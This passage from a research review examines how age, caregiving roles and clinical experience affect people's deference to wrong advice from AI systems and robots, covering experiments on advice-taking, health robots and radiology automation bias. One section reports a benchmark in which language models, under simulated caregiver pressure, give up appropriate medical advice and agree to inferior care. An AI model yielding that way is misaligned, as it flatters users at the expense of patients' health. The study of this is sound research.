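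Members of the same research group later found no effect of age on advice-taking. Leon, Weidemann and colleagues (2024), in *Cognitive and Emotional Factors Influencing the Incorporation of Advice Into Decision Making*, asked 156 Australians aged 19 to 88 to estimate the number of coins in 12 photographed jars. Participants then saw their estimates again, next to advice from an unnamed source, and could revise them. The mean weight of advice was 0.63 among people under 40, 0.67 among those aged 40 to 64, and 0.62 among those aged 65 and over. A rough 95% interval for the difference between the oldest and youngest groups runs from 0.11 lower in the oldest group to 0.09 higher. This makes a large difference unlikely on this task but doesn't exclude a small one.

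Several features of the two experiments could explain the conflict. The researchers chose coins because they expected no age group to know more about them than any other, and a pilot study supported this. Most of the age difference in the rent task came from the novice's advice, and the coin task had no novice adviser. The younger people in the coin study averaged 30 and came from an online panel, so they differed from the undergraduates usually studied. Perhaps most importantly, the older panel members did as well as the younger ones on tests of fluid intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems. If cognitive decline makes people defer, a sample with no sign of decline shouldn't show an age difference, so the coin result doesn't count against that theory.

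The older adults in the coin study also rated the advice as less accurate than the youngest group did (2.8 out of 5, compared with 3.6), but they relied on it just as much. Leon and colleagues suggest that older adults may therefore be more vulnerable to poor advice. The advice was always within 5% of the right number, so the older adults were right to take it despite their doubts. People who take advice they doubt might well do the same when their doubts are justified, but an experiment with only good advice can't test this.

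In *Older adults' decision-making following bad advice*, Leon, Weidemann and Bailey (2024) had 59 students and 54 older adults play the Iowa Gambling Task, in which players choose 100 cards, one at a time, from four decks. Every card wins some play money, and some cards also bring a loss. Two of the decks have bigger wins but lose money over time. In one of them, ten cards win $1,000 and lose $1,250 on average. Before the game, some participants received advice to always choose from one of these bad decks, others received the same advice about the other bad deck, and the rest received none.

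Over the first 20 cards, participants given advice chose the recommended deck more often than those without it, but this difference had disappeared by the 61st card. Older adults did slightly worse overall, taking an average of 25% of their cards from each bad deck, compared with 23% for students. Bad advice did not significantly widen that gap.

The experiment was too small to support the researchers' conclusion that older adults are no more susceptible than young adults to one-off bad advice in this game. Each of the three versions of the game had only about 18 older adults and 20 students. The researchers had planned their sample to detect a difference between age groups, which takes fewer people than detecting a difference in how those groups respond to advice. Older adults showed no clear delay in abandoning advice that was costing them money, which is mildly reassuring. But players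 saw the result of every card and could learn from their losses, while someone who gets a wrong answer about a drug interaction may never find out it was wrong.

### Early studies of automated aids

In 2005, Ho, Wheatley and Scialfa compared how older and younger adults responded to a medication management system. They found that older adults tended to trust such aids more than younger adults did, according to *Decision support aids with anthropomorphic characteristics influence trust and performance* (Pak, Fink and colleagues, 2012).

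Pak and colleagues tested 45 students and 45 adults aged 64 to 83. None of them had diabetes, but they imagined they had recently been diagnosed with it, then answered 30 questions about managing it. Two thirds of each age group had help from a simulated smartphone app, which gave the wrong answer to 10 of the questions. Some saw the app's advice next to a picture of gears, and others next to a picture of a smiling doctor. They could agree with the app, disagree and pick another answer, or accept a 30-second penalty to look at the other options before deciding. They learned the correct answer after every question.

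The age groups relied on the app about equally. On Pak and colleagues' scale from 1 (disagreeing at once) to 4 (agreeing at once), students averaged 2.98 with the gears and 3.29 with the doctor, and older adults averaged 3.09 and 3.34. With the gears, however, older adults trusted the app more, rating their trust at 5.20 out of 7 compared with the students' 4.46. The doctor's picture raised students' trust to 5.40 but barely changed older adults' trust. It made both groups rely on the app more, so trust ratings alone would not have shown its effect on older adults.

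The app improved accuracy in both groups. Without it, students got 49% of the questions right and older adults got 54%, while people who used it got between 62% and 66%. Agreeing with the app every time would have given a score of 67%, so neither group gained anything overall from trying to catch its mistakes.

The time limits may have hidden an age difference. Pak and colleagues gave older adults four minutes per question and students two, to allow for slower reading and mouse use. This was fair for comparing judgement, but it removed much of the time pressure that might lead an older person to accept an app's answer at home or in a pharmacy queue.

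Other research on older people and automation is just as mixed. *Looking for Age Differences in Self-Driving Vehicles* concludes from earlier experiments that older adults tend to depend too much on imperfect automation. However, Pak and colleagues cite work in which older adults underused an aid that was as accurate as they were. Attitudes also vary with the technology. In recent surveys, older people viewed self-driving cars more negatively than younger people did. But in *The Effect of eHMI Malfunctions on Younger and Elderly Pedestrians’ Trust*, an experiment on displays that signal an automated vehicle's intentions, older pedestrians gave the display higher trust ratings than younger pedestrians did, even after it had malfunctioned. These ratings don't show whether older people would have stepped into the road.

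### ChatGPT's arguments against a moral judgement

The app in the diabetes experiment only recommended an answer. A large language model can also generate arguments, and Tamura and colleagues tested whether these change older people's minds more than younger people's. Their 130 participants in Japan read two versions of the trolley problem, a thought experiment in which a runaway trolley is about to kill five people. In the switch dilemma, pulling a switch would divert the trolley so that it killed one person instead. In the footbridge dilemma, pushing a man off a bridge would stop the trolley but kill him.

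Participants used a six-point scale to rate how appropriate the sacrifice would be. They also rated their confidence and the difficulty of the decision. An experimenter then reminded them of their answer and played a video of ChatGPT (GPT-4o, autumn 2024) writing an argument for the opposite view. Everyone who had made the same judgement about a dilemma saw the same text. Participants read the argument aloud and rated the sacrifice again. The researchers counted a reversal when a participant's rating crossed the middle of the scale, from inappropriate to appropriate or vice versa.

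| | Younger adults | Older adults |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 56 | 74 |
| Mean age (range) | 21 (19–28) | 74 (65–83) |
| Had used a large language model | 84% | 12% |
| Confidence in first judgement, switch (1–5) | 2.86 | 3.70 |
| Confidence in first judgement, footbridge (1–5) | 3.05 | 3.57 |
| Reversed, switch | 23% | 39% |
| Reversed, footbridge | 32% | 41% |

Older adults reversed more often in both dilemmas, but the statistical evidence is weak. The age difference in reversals had a p-value of .08 for the two dilemmas together, and in the switch dilemma alone, a rough 95% interval for the gap runs from about zero to 32 percentage points. The age groups did differ significantly in how much they changed their ratings (p = .03). This difference came from the switch dilemma, and there was no sign of it in the footbridge dilemma (p = .62). The researchers measured the size of each change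 regardless of direction, so someone whose opinion hardened after reading ChatGPT's argument also counted as having changed.

The age effect in the switch dilemma was larger after Tamura and colleagues adjusted for IQ, trust in AI, experience with language models, confidence and perceived difficulty. After adjustment, the odds of a reversal were 4.6 times as high for older adults as for younger ones (p = .01), although the 95% interval was very wide, from 1.4 to 15.5. The unadjusted ratio is about 2.1. Confidence probably accounts for much of the increase. Older adults were more confident, and confident people reversed less often, so comparing people with the same confidence widens the gap. In the footbridge dilemma, the adjusted ratio was only 1.2 (p = .73).

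Every participant also took a full intelligence test. The researchers found a link between cognitive ability and reversing a judgement only among older adults in the footbridge dilemma (p = .05), where the 30 people who reversed scored lower on nine of the ten subtests than the 44 who did not. Tamura and colleagues take this as partial support for cognitive offloading. On their account, people with fewer mental resources found it harder to defend their first judgement and relied on the argument they were given.

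The results don't fit well with the idea that cognitive decline makes older adults easier to persuade. If it did, the age difference and the link between cognitive scores and reversal should have appeared in the same dilemma. The age difference was clearest in the switch dilemma, where cognitive scores were unrelated to reversal. Cognitive scores were related to reversal in the footbridge dilemma, but there the age difference was small and could easily be chance.

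The older adults who reversed in the footbridge dilemma also had lower vocabulary scores. Because vocabulary was the one subtest on which the older group did about as well as the students, this suggests that reversing was linked at least partly to a long-standing difference in ability or education, and not only to ageing.

Holding IQ constant doesn't solve the problem either, because an IQ score compares people with others their own age. The two groups had similar average IQs (119 and 116), but on a test of processing speed the students scored 104 and the older adults 67. The adjusted analysis therefore compared students with much slower older adults, and it can't show whether slowness explains the difference between them.

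Tamura and colleagues offer another explanation that doesn't involve decline. In the switch dilemma, 65% of participants approved of the sacrifice at first, so most of them read a ChatGPT argument against it. Earlier research suggests that older adults put more weight on moral rules, such as the rule against killing, so they may have found that argument more convincing than students did. If so, the same argument might have been just as persuasive from a source other than AI, such as a newspaper column.

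People who found the decision difficult were more likely to reverse it in both dilemmas, and those who were less confident were more likely to reverse it in the switch dilemma. Neither trust in AI nor experience with language models predicted reversal in either dilemma, and the age groups trusted AI about equally. A care home that wanted to know which residents a chatbot might sway would probably learn more by asking them how sure they were about the particular decision than by asking what they thought of AI.

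The design limits conclusions about harm. The dilemmas have no agreed right answer, so a reversal isn't necessarily a mistake. A woman who changes her mind after reading five considerations she had overlooked may be reasoning well. The study also had no group that read the same arguments from a human adviser, and no group that answered twice without reading any arguments. Some people may have changed their answer because an experimenter had just reminded them of it and asked them to read the case against it aloud. Older adults might feel that pressure more or less than students do.

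The groups also differed greatly in their experience of AI. Only nine of the 74 older adults had ever used a language model, so their reactions could reflect the novelty of the technology as much as their age, and statistical adjustment can do little to separate the two. The older adults also had an average IQ well above the norm for their age, and Tamura and colleagues note that a more typical group might show a stronger link between cognitive ability and persuasion.

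### The same group's music study

Ishibashi, Tamura and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI Compensates for Age-Related Cognitive Decline in Decision Making*, report a second set of results on older adults and ChatGPT, almost certainly from the same participants as the first. Both studies tested 56 younger and 74 older adults, with the same numbers of men and women and identical means and standard deviations for age. In both, participants took the intelligence test on one day and made their decisions on another. A count of studies on age and AI should treat these two as one sample.

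Participants chose one song for a road trip and another for a journey in a spacecraft. They chose first from songs they could recall in five minutes, and then from suggestions that ChatGPT made to suit their tastes. Both age groups found the choice easier with ChatGPT and were about equally satisfied either way. Without ChatGPT, older adults with lower cognitive scores found the road-trip choice harder, but their scores were not significantly linked to the difficulty they reported when they used it.

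This fits the idea that AI saves effort for people who find a task hard, but other explanations are at least as likely. The ChatGPT round always came second, when participants had already spent five minutes thinking about the same question. Picking from a list is also easier than recalling songs from memory, whoever wrote the list. Ishibashi and colleagues had expected older adults to benefit more than students, but the students' difficulty ratings fell further. The study also can't measure deference, because participants in the ChatGPT round had to choose one of ChatGPT's songs.

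### Age and wrong advice from AI

MIT AgeLab's *When the Chatbot Becomes the Doctor* puts the role of age first among the open questions about trust in medical AI. A family deciding whether to give an eighty-year-old a health chatbot needs to know whether she is more likely than her grandchildren to abandon a right answer when the chatbot gives a wrong one. Experiments that use moral dilemmas or song choices can't answer this question, because those tasks have no wrong answers.

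Recent experiments with AI advice have found age effects in both directions. In *Algorithm, expert, or both?*, the likelihood that people relied on the AI's advice fell by 0.36 percentage points with each year of age. If the decline were linear, a seventy-year-old would rely on the advice 18 percentage points less often than a twenty-year-old. This gap is about as large as the one Tamura and colleagues found in the switch dilemma, but in the opposite direction. The analysis controlled for people's confidence in their first decision, so differences in confidence are unlikely to explain the decline. However, the figure describes how often people relied on the advice, not how often it misled them. The linear trend may also not hold after seventy, when people of the same age can differ greatly in health and cognitive ability.

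*What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) reports that members of the US public followed incorrect AI advice in 9.0% of trials, while cadets at the US military academy at West Point did so in 3.9%. Cadets are younger than the public on average, but they also differ in education and military training and had to win a place at the academy, so the difference may not be due to age. The two drone experiments by Holbrook and colleagues have the same weakness. Both groups in the West Point comparison were also more likely to reject correct advice than to follow incorrect advice, so a warning not to trust the AI could have made their decisions worse.

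Pak and colleagues may already have collected the data for a better comparison in 2012. Their app gave students and older adults the same ten wrong answers, but their reliance score combined these with the twenty right ones. The original records would show how often each group accepted the wrong answers. This would not be a harmful switch rate, because nobody answered before seeing the app's advice. But the participants who worked without the app answered the same ten questions, and their accuracy would show how many questions each age group could get right alone.

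## Robot advice to older adults and caregivers

In most of the experiments above, older adults got advice from a screen. A robot can give the same advice, but it is also in the room, speaks aloud and may already be helping the person with other things.

Physical presence may matter less than whether a robot seems suited to the task. *I am Robot, Your Health Adviser for Older Adults* (Giorgi, Minutolo and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which people who knew the task in advance preferred a human adviser for a social task and leaned towards a robot for an analytical one. It also cites a study of children in hospital with type 1 diabetes. More than 90% accepted the idea of a robot's advice about blood glucose levels, but fewer accepted it for calculating insulin doses. *Trust in robot-mediated health information* (Cameron, Sarda Gou and Sbaffi, 2020) suggests that people may judge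 health information from a robot by different criteria than online information. A web page usually shows who published it, and going back over a sentence is easier in text than in speech.

In *Human and Robot Assistance for Cognitive Load in Younger and Older Adults*, Varrasi, Vagnetti and colleagues asked 30 younger and 30 older adults to connect numbers and letters scattered over a large sheet of paper. In some rounds a person read out which ones to connect, and in others a humanoid robot called NAO did. Participants did better with either kind of help than alone. But older adults made more mistakes and reported a heavier mental load with the robot than with the person, and their levels of cortisol, a stress hormone, rose after working with the robot. Younger adults showed no such difference in accuracy or reported load. The study didn't involve wrong advice, but someone struggling to keep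 up with a robot's instructions presumably has less attention left for checking them.

A robot might also exert social pressure. *Children conform, adults resist* (Vollmer, Read and colleagues, 2018) used a classic test from the 1950s, in which people say aloud which of three lines matches a fourth after hearing others give an obviously wrong answer. Three NAO robots answered before the participant and agreed on a wrong answer in 12 of 18 rounds. Adults were no less accurate with the robots than alone, although three human actors in the same role misled them. Children aged 7 to 9 became less accurate with the robots, and 74% of their errors in those 12 rounds matched the robots' answer. Only 20 adults faced the robots, and the average age of adults in the study was 31, so the result is weak evidence about 80-year-olds. The study also tested pressure to agree when people could see the right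 answer, whereas someone who asks a robot about her medicines usually wants information she doesn't have.

A robot's role in daily care is the hardest feature to study. A resident who relies on a robot for her meals may be reluctant to ignore its advice about her medication, but she will also have seen it fail more often than a participant in a laboratory study would. Existing research can't settle whether her reliance or her experience of its failures has the stronger effect. Gul, Turner and Fuentes (2025), in *Conventions and research challenges in considering trust with socially assistive robots*, found that studies of older adults' trust in assistive robots mostly took place in laboratories and relied on questionnaires and interviews. Many of the studies recruited healthy people without age-related disabilities.

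### A robot that recommended supplements

The supplements study by Giorgi and colleagues shares these limits, but it did test health advice from a real robot. Thirty people aged 60 to 80 came one at a time to a laboratory in Plymouth, England, furnished as a living room. Each ticked the symptoms they had felt over the past week. An actor playing a pharmacy assistant then put two coloured boxes on the table, each representing a supplement, and told the participant to ask the robot, NAO, about the supplements' benefits and dose. The assistant described NAO as a professional health adviser. Its answers came from a fixed database based on public guidance from Britain's National Health Service, so it couldn't make up facts as a language model might.

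For half of the participants, the robot only answered questions. For the other 15, it ended by recommending a third supplement that the assistant had not supplied and asking them to fetch it from a cabinet.

The assistant had told everyone not to swallow anything, so the study couldn't measure how many people would actually take the extra supplement. All 15 people asked the robot for more information about it, and afterwards they rated, from 1 to 7, whether they would have taken it if it had been real. The average was above the midpoint, as was their average trust in the advice, and they generally reported little discomfort. Giorgi and colleagues conclude that trust went together with compliance, but they didn't test the relationship because the group was so small. The averages alone can't show whether the people who trusted the robot were the ones who would have taken the supplement.

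The study also cannot show whether older adults defer to a robot's mistakes. The third supplement matched the symptoms participants had reported, so accepting it was reasonable. It added to the assistant's advice without contradicting it. The assistant had also vouched for the robot, so participants may have been trusting her judgement as much as the robot's. The study had no human adviser or younger group for comparison, so even a precise compliance rate would have been hard to interpret.

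The clearest change was in participants' trust in a robot's advice about prescription medicines, which the robot never discussed. Among those whose questions the robot only answered, this trust fell from 4.47 out of 7 before the session to 3.53 afterwards. In the group that received a recommendation, it fell by 0.53 points, which was not statistically significant. Giorgi and colleagues speculate that trust was protected in the second group because a robot that takes the initiative seems more expert. But the two declines did not differ significantly (95% interval for the difference −0.78 to 1.58), so this explanation has little support. Across both groups, trust in advice about prescription medicines fell by 0.73 points, while trust in advice about supplements hardly changed. After meeting the robot, these older adults seem to have become more cautious about using it for higher-stakes advice,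 which doesn't suggest blind faith in it.

### Robots that make mistakes

An earlier pilot in the same laboratory came closer to testing wrong advice because its robot, unlike the medication robot in the video experiment, was plainly wrong. In *Friendly but Faulty*, Giorgi, Tirotto and colleagues (2022) had NAO tell 17 people, most of them over 60, which of two coloured pills to take. The pills sat in cups labelled "daytime" and "night-time", and the researchers had told participants which colour was which. For ten of them, the robot said it was time for the daytime pill but pointed to the night-time one. It asked whether the instruction was clear, then apologised and corrected itself.

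Trust averaged 3.12 out of 5 among people who saw the error and 3.67 among those who didn't, a difference that could easily be chance in groups of ten and seven. Giorgi and colleagues rated people's reactions as positive, neutral or negative, but did not measure whether they would have followed the wrong instruction. The pause before the correction would have been a good time to measure this, because participants had just received the instruction and could see the evidence against it. The interviews suggest that participants would have differed in whether they followed it. A man of 77 said, "You've got to trust the robot", while a woman of 83 said it seemed "irrelevant to my intellectual process of decision-making".

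Mistakes can make a robot more appealing. In *Older Adults’ Perceptions of Robots with Differing Intelligence in Social Multi-Robot Interactions*, Giorgi, Rajapakse and colleagues (2025) had 23 people aged 60 to 80 play a word game with two robots. One robot always answered correctly, while the other made errors, such as offering "Pucharest" as a city beginning with P, and admitted them when the first robot corrected it. Participants rated the accurate robot as more trustworthy, but when they had to pick one to lead a meditation session, 10 of the 23 picked the one that had made mistakes. One person said they chose it "Because he gets it wrong sometimes", and another felt protective towards it.

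Eight of the 23 participants chose a robot they didn't trust more than the other one. People can evidently want a robot's company for reasons largely unrelated to its accuracy, and a meditation session gives them no wrong answers to accept or reject. Since all the participants were older adults, the experiment also can't show whether liking fallible robots is related to age.

In *Do Mistakes Matter?*, Wald, Puthuveetil and Erickson (2024) compared ten people at a university in Pittsburgh, with a mean age of 26, with nine residents of a nearby independent living facility, with a mean age of 82. A robot arm scooped up food and brought the spoon close to each participant's mouth nine times. The first three attempts went well. During the other six, the robot made three planned errors, which could include bringing an empty spoon, tipping food onto the person or catching the bowl and flinging food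 at them. Participants filled in a trust questionnaire after every three attempts.

The younger group's ratings of the robot's reliability, competence and understandability fell once the errors began and stayed down. The older group's ratings did not change significantly. Wald and colleagues conclude that older adults' trust was more resilient to errors, but the size of the change did not differ significantly between the groups on any part of the questionnaire. The experiment therefore hasn't shown a difference between the groups, though with only nine and ten people in them, it could have missed a large one.

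When the researchers asked whether the feeding robot had performed as expected, eight of nine younger people mentioned errors, but only four of nine older people did. (The recording of the tenth younger person was unusable.) If this difference is real, it has several possible explanations, and only some are worrying. If the older people who didn't mention errors had not noticed them, they might also miss a robot's mistake with their medicines. But they may have noticed and been too polite to complain, or thought a spilled spoonful not worth mentioning.

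The older group may also have been judging the robot on something other than performance. When they discussed using or buying it, 83% of their statements concerned matters such as cost, human contact or whether a particular person would accept it, compared with 52% for younger people. *Exploring Older Adults' Perceptions of Trust in Human-Robot Interactions*, a study with another household robot, reports that trust questionnaires based on human qualities such as sincerity and morality did not match older adults' own ideas of what builds trust. A stable questionnaire score may therefore mean only that the questions did not measure what had changed.

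The groups differed in more than age. Half of the younger people had worked with robots before, but none of the older people had. A second robot, which also made errors, washed the younger people's legs, in some cases before the feeding task. The researchers asked younger people whether they would buy the feeding robot for a parent or grandparent, and older people whether they would buy it for themselves later in life. People choosing for someone else may well pay more attention to whether the robot works.

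The older group's ratings should not be called overtrust. The robot gave no advice, and participants could do little except watch it and decide whether to lean forward for the spoon. In the washing task, the younger group's ratings dipped and then almost recovered even though the errors continued, but this does not show that young people overtrust washing robots. A better test would record what people do after an error, because a resident might give the robot the same score as before but sensibly sit well back from the next spoonful.

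### Why deciding for someone else may be different

The person who acts on a robot's advice is often not the person it affects. When a robot advises that an older woman's pill is due, her son or a paid care worker might decide whether to give it to her. Family caregivers are usually unpaid and untrained, and look after one person they have known for years. Paid caregivers, such as nurses and home aides, look after several people, follow an employer's procedures and usually have a supervisor to ask. A result for one group may therefore not hold for the other.

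None of the robot experiments above asked people to act on advice about someone else's care. There are only theoretical reasons to think this would change how much they defer.

Being responsible for someone else could increase or reduce a caregiver's deference to a robot's advice. A man who would skip one of his own tablets on a hunch may not feel entitled to take that risk with his wife's. He might therefore check the advice more carefully, or accept it without checking because he doesn't want the decision to be his alone.

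Fear of blame may make paid staff more likely to follow a robot's advice if their employer has approved the robot, as it may for doctors whose hospital has adopted an AI system. It may make family caregivers less likely to do so, since few people would want to tell their siblings that they gave their father a double dose on a robot's advice.

Fatigue seems more likely to increase deference than reduce it. Someone who has been up three times in the night has little energy to read a leaflet. *Human-Centered Reflections on Care Robots* (Londoño, Baumann and colleagues, 2026) cites a Brazilian study in which caregivers' acceptance of social robots was more closely related to their workload than to their experience of caregiving. Accepting a robot is different from following its advice, but the result is consistent with overstretched people being the most willing to hand over tasks.

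Family caregivers' knowledge of the patient should protect against some AI errors but not others. A daughter may know that her father has already had his tablet, or that he fell the last time he took it. If the AI system lacks these facts, she has good reason to overrule it. Her knowledge of him doesn't help when the system is wrong about how two drugs interact. She also can't feel her father's symptoms, so she lacks some evidence he would have if he were deciding for himself. An experiment could therefore make family caregivers look careful or gullible, depending on which kind of error it used.

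Experiments on advice usually force people to accept or reject it, but a caregiver who is unsure can also ask a professional, such as a pharmacist, which often leads to a delay instead of a mistake. This is easier for an aide with a nurse nearby than for a husband providing care at home late on a Sunday night. Experiments without this option may exaggerate the harm that wrong advice would do in a care home, while representing the husband's situation fairly.

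### When the AI agrees with the caregiver

Mishra, Beniwal and colleagues (2026), in *When Pleasing the User Compromises Care*, tested whether language models give in to caregivers who want something worse for the patient. They wrote 450 cases based on clinical guidelines and reference works, divided equally between older adults, children and animals. Another language model played the caregiver, who either asked a neutral question or pressed for an inferior option for up to five exchanges.

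Pressing for the inferior option made the models much more likely to abandon appropriate advice. Among cases that a model had handled well when asked neutrally, this pressure raised the share that ended in inappropriate advice by 10 to 51 percentage points, depending on the model, compared with neutral conversations of the same length. Most of the increase came after the first reply. Claude Sonnet 5, for example, gave inappropriate advice in 7% of these cases in its first reply, 42% after one follow-up message and 70% by the fifth exchange. In a set of cases about older people, the results were similar whether the patient or the patient's adult child made the request. The models often failed to ask the adult child what the patient wanted, although the American Medical Association's guidance says that people deciding for a patient should go by the patient's known wishes or best interests.

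Because the caregivers were simulated, the benchmark can't show how real ones would respond. It does show that the usual measures of deference can miss harm when a chatbot agrees with what a caregiver already wanted to do. Suppose a woman wants to stop her mother's physiotherapy because the journeys exhaust them both, and a chatbot eventually agrees. She hasn't changed her answer, so her harmful switch rate is zero, but without the chatbot's approval she might have called the physiotherapist first. To detect this harm, researchers would need to record caregivers' confidence and whether they plan to consult anyone, both before and after the conversation.

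### Accepting a care robot and following its advice

Londoño and colleagues used Prolific to survey 298 people who reported professional experience in healthcare or an affiliation with it. Of these, 152 were in the United States and 146 were in Mexico and Chile, which the analysis treated as one group. The results therefore describe people who work in care, not families. Participants watched short videos of robots that deliver supplies, help patients into bed, monitor vital signs and help patients walk. They rated each robot on several scales from 1 to 7 and could add comments about ethics.

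Ratings were mostly favourable in both groups, but the Mexican and Chilean group had more positive attitudes to all four robots. Their average attitude score for the robot that monitors vital signs was 5.99, compared with 5.36 for the Americans. Yet they were less likely to say they intended to use any of the robots in the next year or two (3.78 against 4.52 for the same robot). This may reflect whether they expect to find such robots at work, since Londoño and colleagues describe healthcare robots as less common in Latin America.

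The survey measures acceptance of care robots, not deference to them. Participants received no advice, so they never had to choose between a robot's judgement and their own. If two measures of acceptance can rank the groups in opposite orders, neither can reliably predict which group would more often follow a robot's mistake. Researchers could test this with the monitoring robot by showing care workers a patient who looks ill along with a normal reading from the robot, and recording who takes the blood pressure again by hand.

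### A minimum experiment with caregivers

None of these studies gave caregivers wrong AI advice and recorded what they did. The simplest useful experiment would give the same people advice, some of it wrong, about their own care and about a relative's. Comparing each person's responses to the two kinds of advice would control for stable differences between people, such as education and general readiness to trust machines.

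The researchers could write 24 questions about common medicines, each in two versions. One version might ask, "You have taken paracetamol for a headache. Can you also take this cold remedy?", and the other would ask the same about the participant's mother. Each caregiver would answer 12 questions about themselves and 12 about their mother. Half of the participants would get the opposite version of each question, because otherwise a difference between the two sets of answers might only mean that one set was harder. The experiment would follow the usual two-stage procedure, with wrong advice on six questions in each set, and those six would vary between participants.

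Participants should also be able to choose "I would ask a pharmacist first", which would involve a short wait. Researchers would need to report this choice separately, because a caregiver who gives up a right answer to check it has not been misled in the same way as one who adopts the wrong answer. If people switched to wrong answers less often for their mothers than for themselves, but only because they chose to ask the pharmacist more often, the result would hold only where there is a pharmacist to ask.

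A caregiver who gets 70% of the questions right unaided would contribute about four cases to the harmful switch rate in each set. That is too few to estimate one person's rate, but 100 such caregivers would provide roughly 420 cases about themselves and 420 about their mothers. The beneficial switch rate would show whether any extra caution also led them to reject good advice.

This design would mainly test the effect of responsibility, because the questions include the same facts for everyone. To study knowledge of the patient, researchers would need to ask about the relative's actual medicines and habits, and have a pharmacist determine the right answers for each family. Paid caregivers could answer the original questions about a client instead of a parent. But the client is also unrelated to the caregiver and a source of income, so a difference between paid and family caregivers could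 have more than one explanation.

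## Clinical experience and wrong advice from AI

Clinicians, unlike most family caregivers, are trained to make the decisions that the AI advises on. It is hard to say how well this training protects them from an AI system's mistakes, partly because researchers use "expertise" to mean four different things: years in practice, which are the easiest to count; specialty, which separates a radiologist from an emergency doctor who also reads chest X-rays; measured skill, or how often someone gets the task right unaided; and experience using AI systems.

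Doctors with more clinical experience are often no better at a specific task. In the eardrum study, medical students got 64% of the photographs right without help. Doctors with six to ten years of clinical work did no better, and doctors with five years or less did slightly worse (61%). The students had all completed a course on ear, nose and throat medicine, and Hedman and colleagues point out that doctors with years of clinical work may not have spent those years looking at eardrums.

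Years of experience can also be a poor measure of practice. In *The impact of AI suggestions on radiologists’ decisions*, an experiment with 92 radiologists, participants reported their experience with mammograms and with AI tools separately. More than half read fewer than ten mammograms a week, and 12% had not read one for more than a year. A radiologist who reads eight mammograms a week reads about 4,000 in ten years, as many as a colleague who reads 80 a week reads in one year.

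### Why skill may not be enough

Skill should protect people from wrong advice because it lets them form their own answer to compare with the advice. A radiologist who has already decided that a shape on a brain scan is a normal loop of artery will notice the disagreement if the software marks it as an aneurysm, a dangerous bulge in a blood vessel.

This works only if she forms her own answer. Clinical software often shows its advice from the start, and *Do as AI say* (Gaube, Suresh and colleagues, 2021) suggests that a diagnosis on the screen can anchor doctors and lead them to look for features that confirm it. Routine may make this worse. In *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram*, a news item from the Radiological Society of North America, the radiologist Thomas Dratsch says the repetitive, standardised nature of breast screening is one reason to worry about automation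 bias.

Kim, Schramm and colleagues (2025), in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms*, found that AI support cut the average time radiologists spent on a brain scan from 179 to 136 seconds. Very experienced radiologists saved 23% of their time, about as much as everyone else. The faster reading is welcome if they skipped only unnecessary work, but a radiologist who searches less has less independent basis for judging the software's answer.

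A clinician who has seen a system get hundreds of cases right also has a sensible reason to check new ones less carefully. Long use may also weaken the skill she needs to catch its mistakes. Sánchez cites a study in which the rate at which doctors detected precancerous growths during colonoscopy without AI fell from 28.4% to 22.4% after they had used AI routinely, though a before-and-after comparison can't rule out other causes.

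Finally, a doctor can recognise that the AI's advice is wrong and still act on it. Two of the nine radiologists in the aneurysm study said that they would feel compelled to order an extra scan for whatever the AI had flagged, even if they doubted that there was an aneurysm, because of the possible legal consequences.

### Wrong suggestions on mammograms

Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) ran the best-known experiment on experience and wrong advice, reported in *Automation Bias in Mammography*. They had 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms and rate each on BI-RADS, a standard scale that helps doctors decide what to do next. A supposed AI system suggested a rating for every mammogram. Its first ten suggestions were right, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Diagnostic Imaging's *What a New Study Reveals About AI, Bias and Mammography Assessment* gives the size and experience of each group of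 radiologists.

| | Inexperienced | Moderately experienced | Very experienced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologists | 11 | 11 | 5 |
| Average experience with mammograms | 5 months | 13 months | 130 months |
| Ratings correct with right advice | 80% | 81% | 82% |
| Ratings correct with wrong advice | 20% | 25% | 46% |

Experience seems to have helped a good deal, though even the very experienced radiologists misread more than half of the mammograms that came with wrong advice. But nobody read the mammograms without advice, a limitation the researchers acknowledged. We therefore can't calculate a harmful switch rate for any group, and very different rates could have produced the same results.

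With wrong advice, the beginners got 20% of those 12 mammograms right and the very experienced radiologists 46%. Whether experience made radiologists harder to mislead depends on how many each group would have got right alone. If the beginners would have got 35% right and the very experienced 80%, wrong advice made both groups give up 43% of their right answers, and experience made people better at reading mammograms but no harder to mislead. If the unaided figures would have been 60% and 65%, the beginners gave up two thirds of their right answers and the very experienced less than a third.

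The results with right advice don't establish how clinical experience affects radiologists' responses to wrong advice. With right advice, radiologists with five months' experience scored almost the same as those with more than ten years. The two groups are unlikely to be equally skilled, so the advice had probably raised the beginners' scores.

Some further evidence suggests that beginners did follow the AI more. When its suggestion was too high, inexperienced radiologists' ratings were more biased (a score of 4.0) than those of the moderately experienced (2.4) or the very experienced (1.2). If beginners were merely bad at the task, they would presumably have made mistakes in both directions, although they may also be quicker to call a mammogram suspicious. Inexperienced radiologists gave the AI's accuracy a median rating of 9 out of 10 and their own skill a 2, so many of them had no strong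 opinion to defend.

The very experienced group had only five people. It's reasonable to conclude that radiologists who have read mammograms for a decade can still be misled by wrong advice, but the group is too small to show how much their experience protects them.

### Experiments with unaided readings

Unlike the mammogram study, the aneurysm study let researchers compare how each radiologist rated the same spot with and without a false alarm from the AI. Nine radiologists read 20 brain scans twice, at least four weeks apart, once with commercial AI software and once without. On half of the scans, the software had marked at least one harmless structure as an aneurysm.

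Without AI, the three groups were about equally sure that these spots were harmless. Radiologists in their first year of neuroradiology rated 19 of 30 as certainly not an aneurysm, board-certified radiologists 18 and specialist neuroradiologists 19. When the AI wrongly flagged the spots, the number fell to 7 for the first-year radiologists and 14 for the board-certified radiologists, but stayed at 19 for the specialists. The follow-up MRI scans recommended for these spots also rose from 9 to 21 among the first-year radiologists, while they fell from 8 to 6 among the specialists.

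This is the clearest evidence that experience protects against wrong AI advice, because the groups started at the same level and floor effects can't explain the result. But each group had only three people, so one unusually stubborn or suggestible reader could have changed the result. The specialists were also older than the beginners (36 to 50, compared with 26 to 30) and had different training, so we can't tell from this study which difference mattered.

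Kim and colleagues focused on false alarms, but experienced readers may be more easily misled when the software misses an aneurysm. Many of the radiologists assumed that a commercial product must have high sensitivity, meaning it catches nearly all real aneurysms, and showed little concern about what it might overlook.

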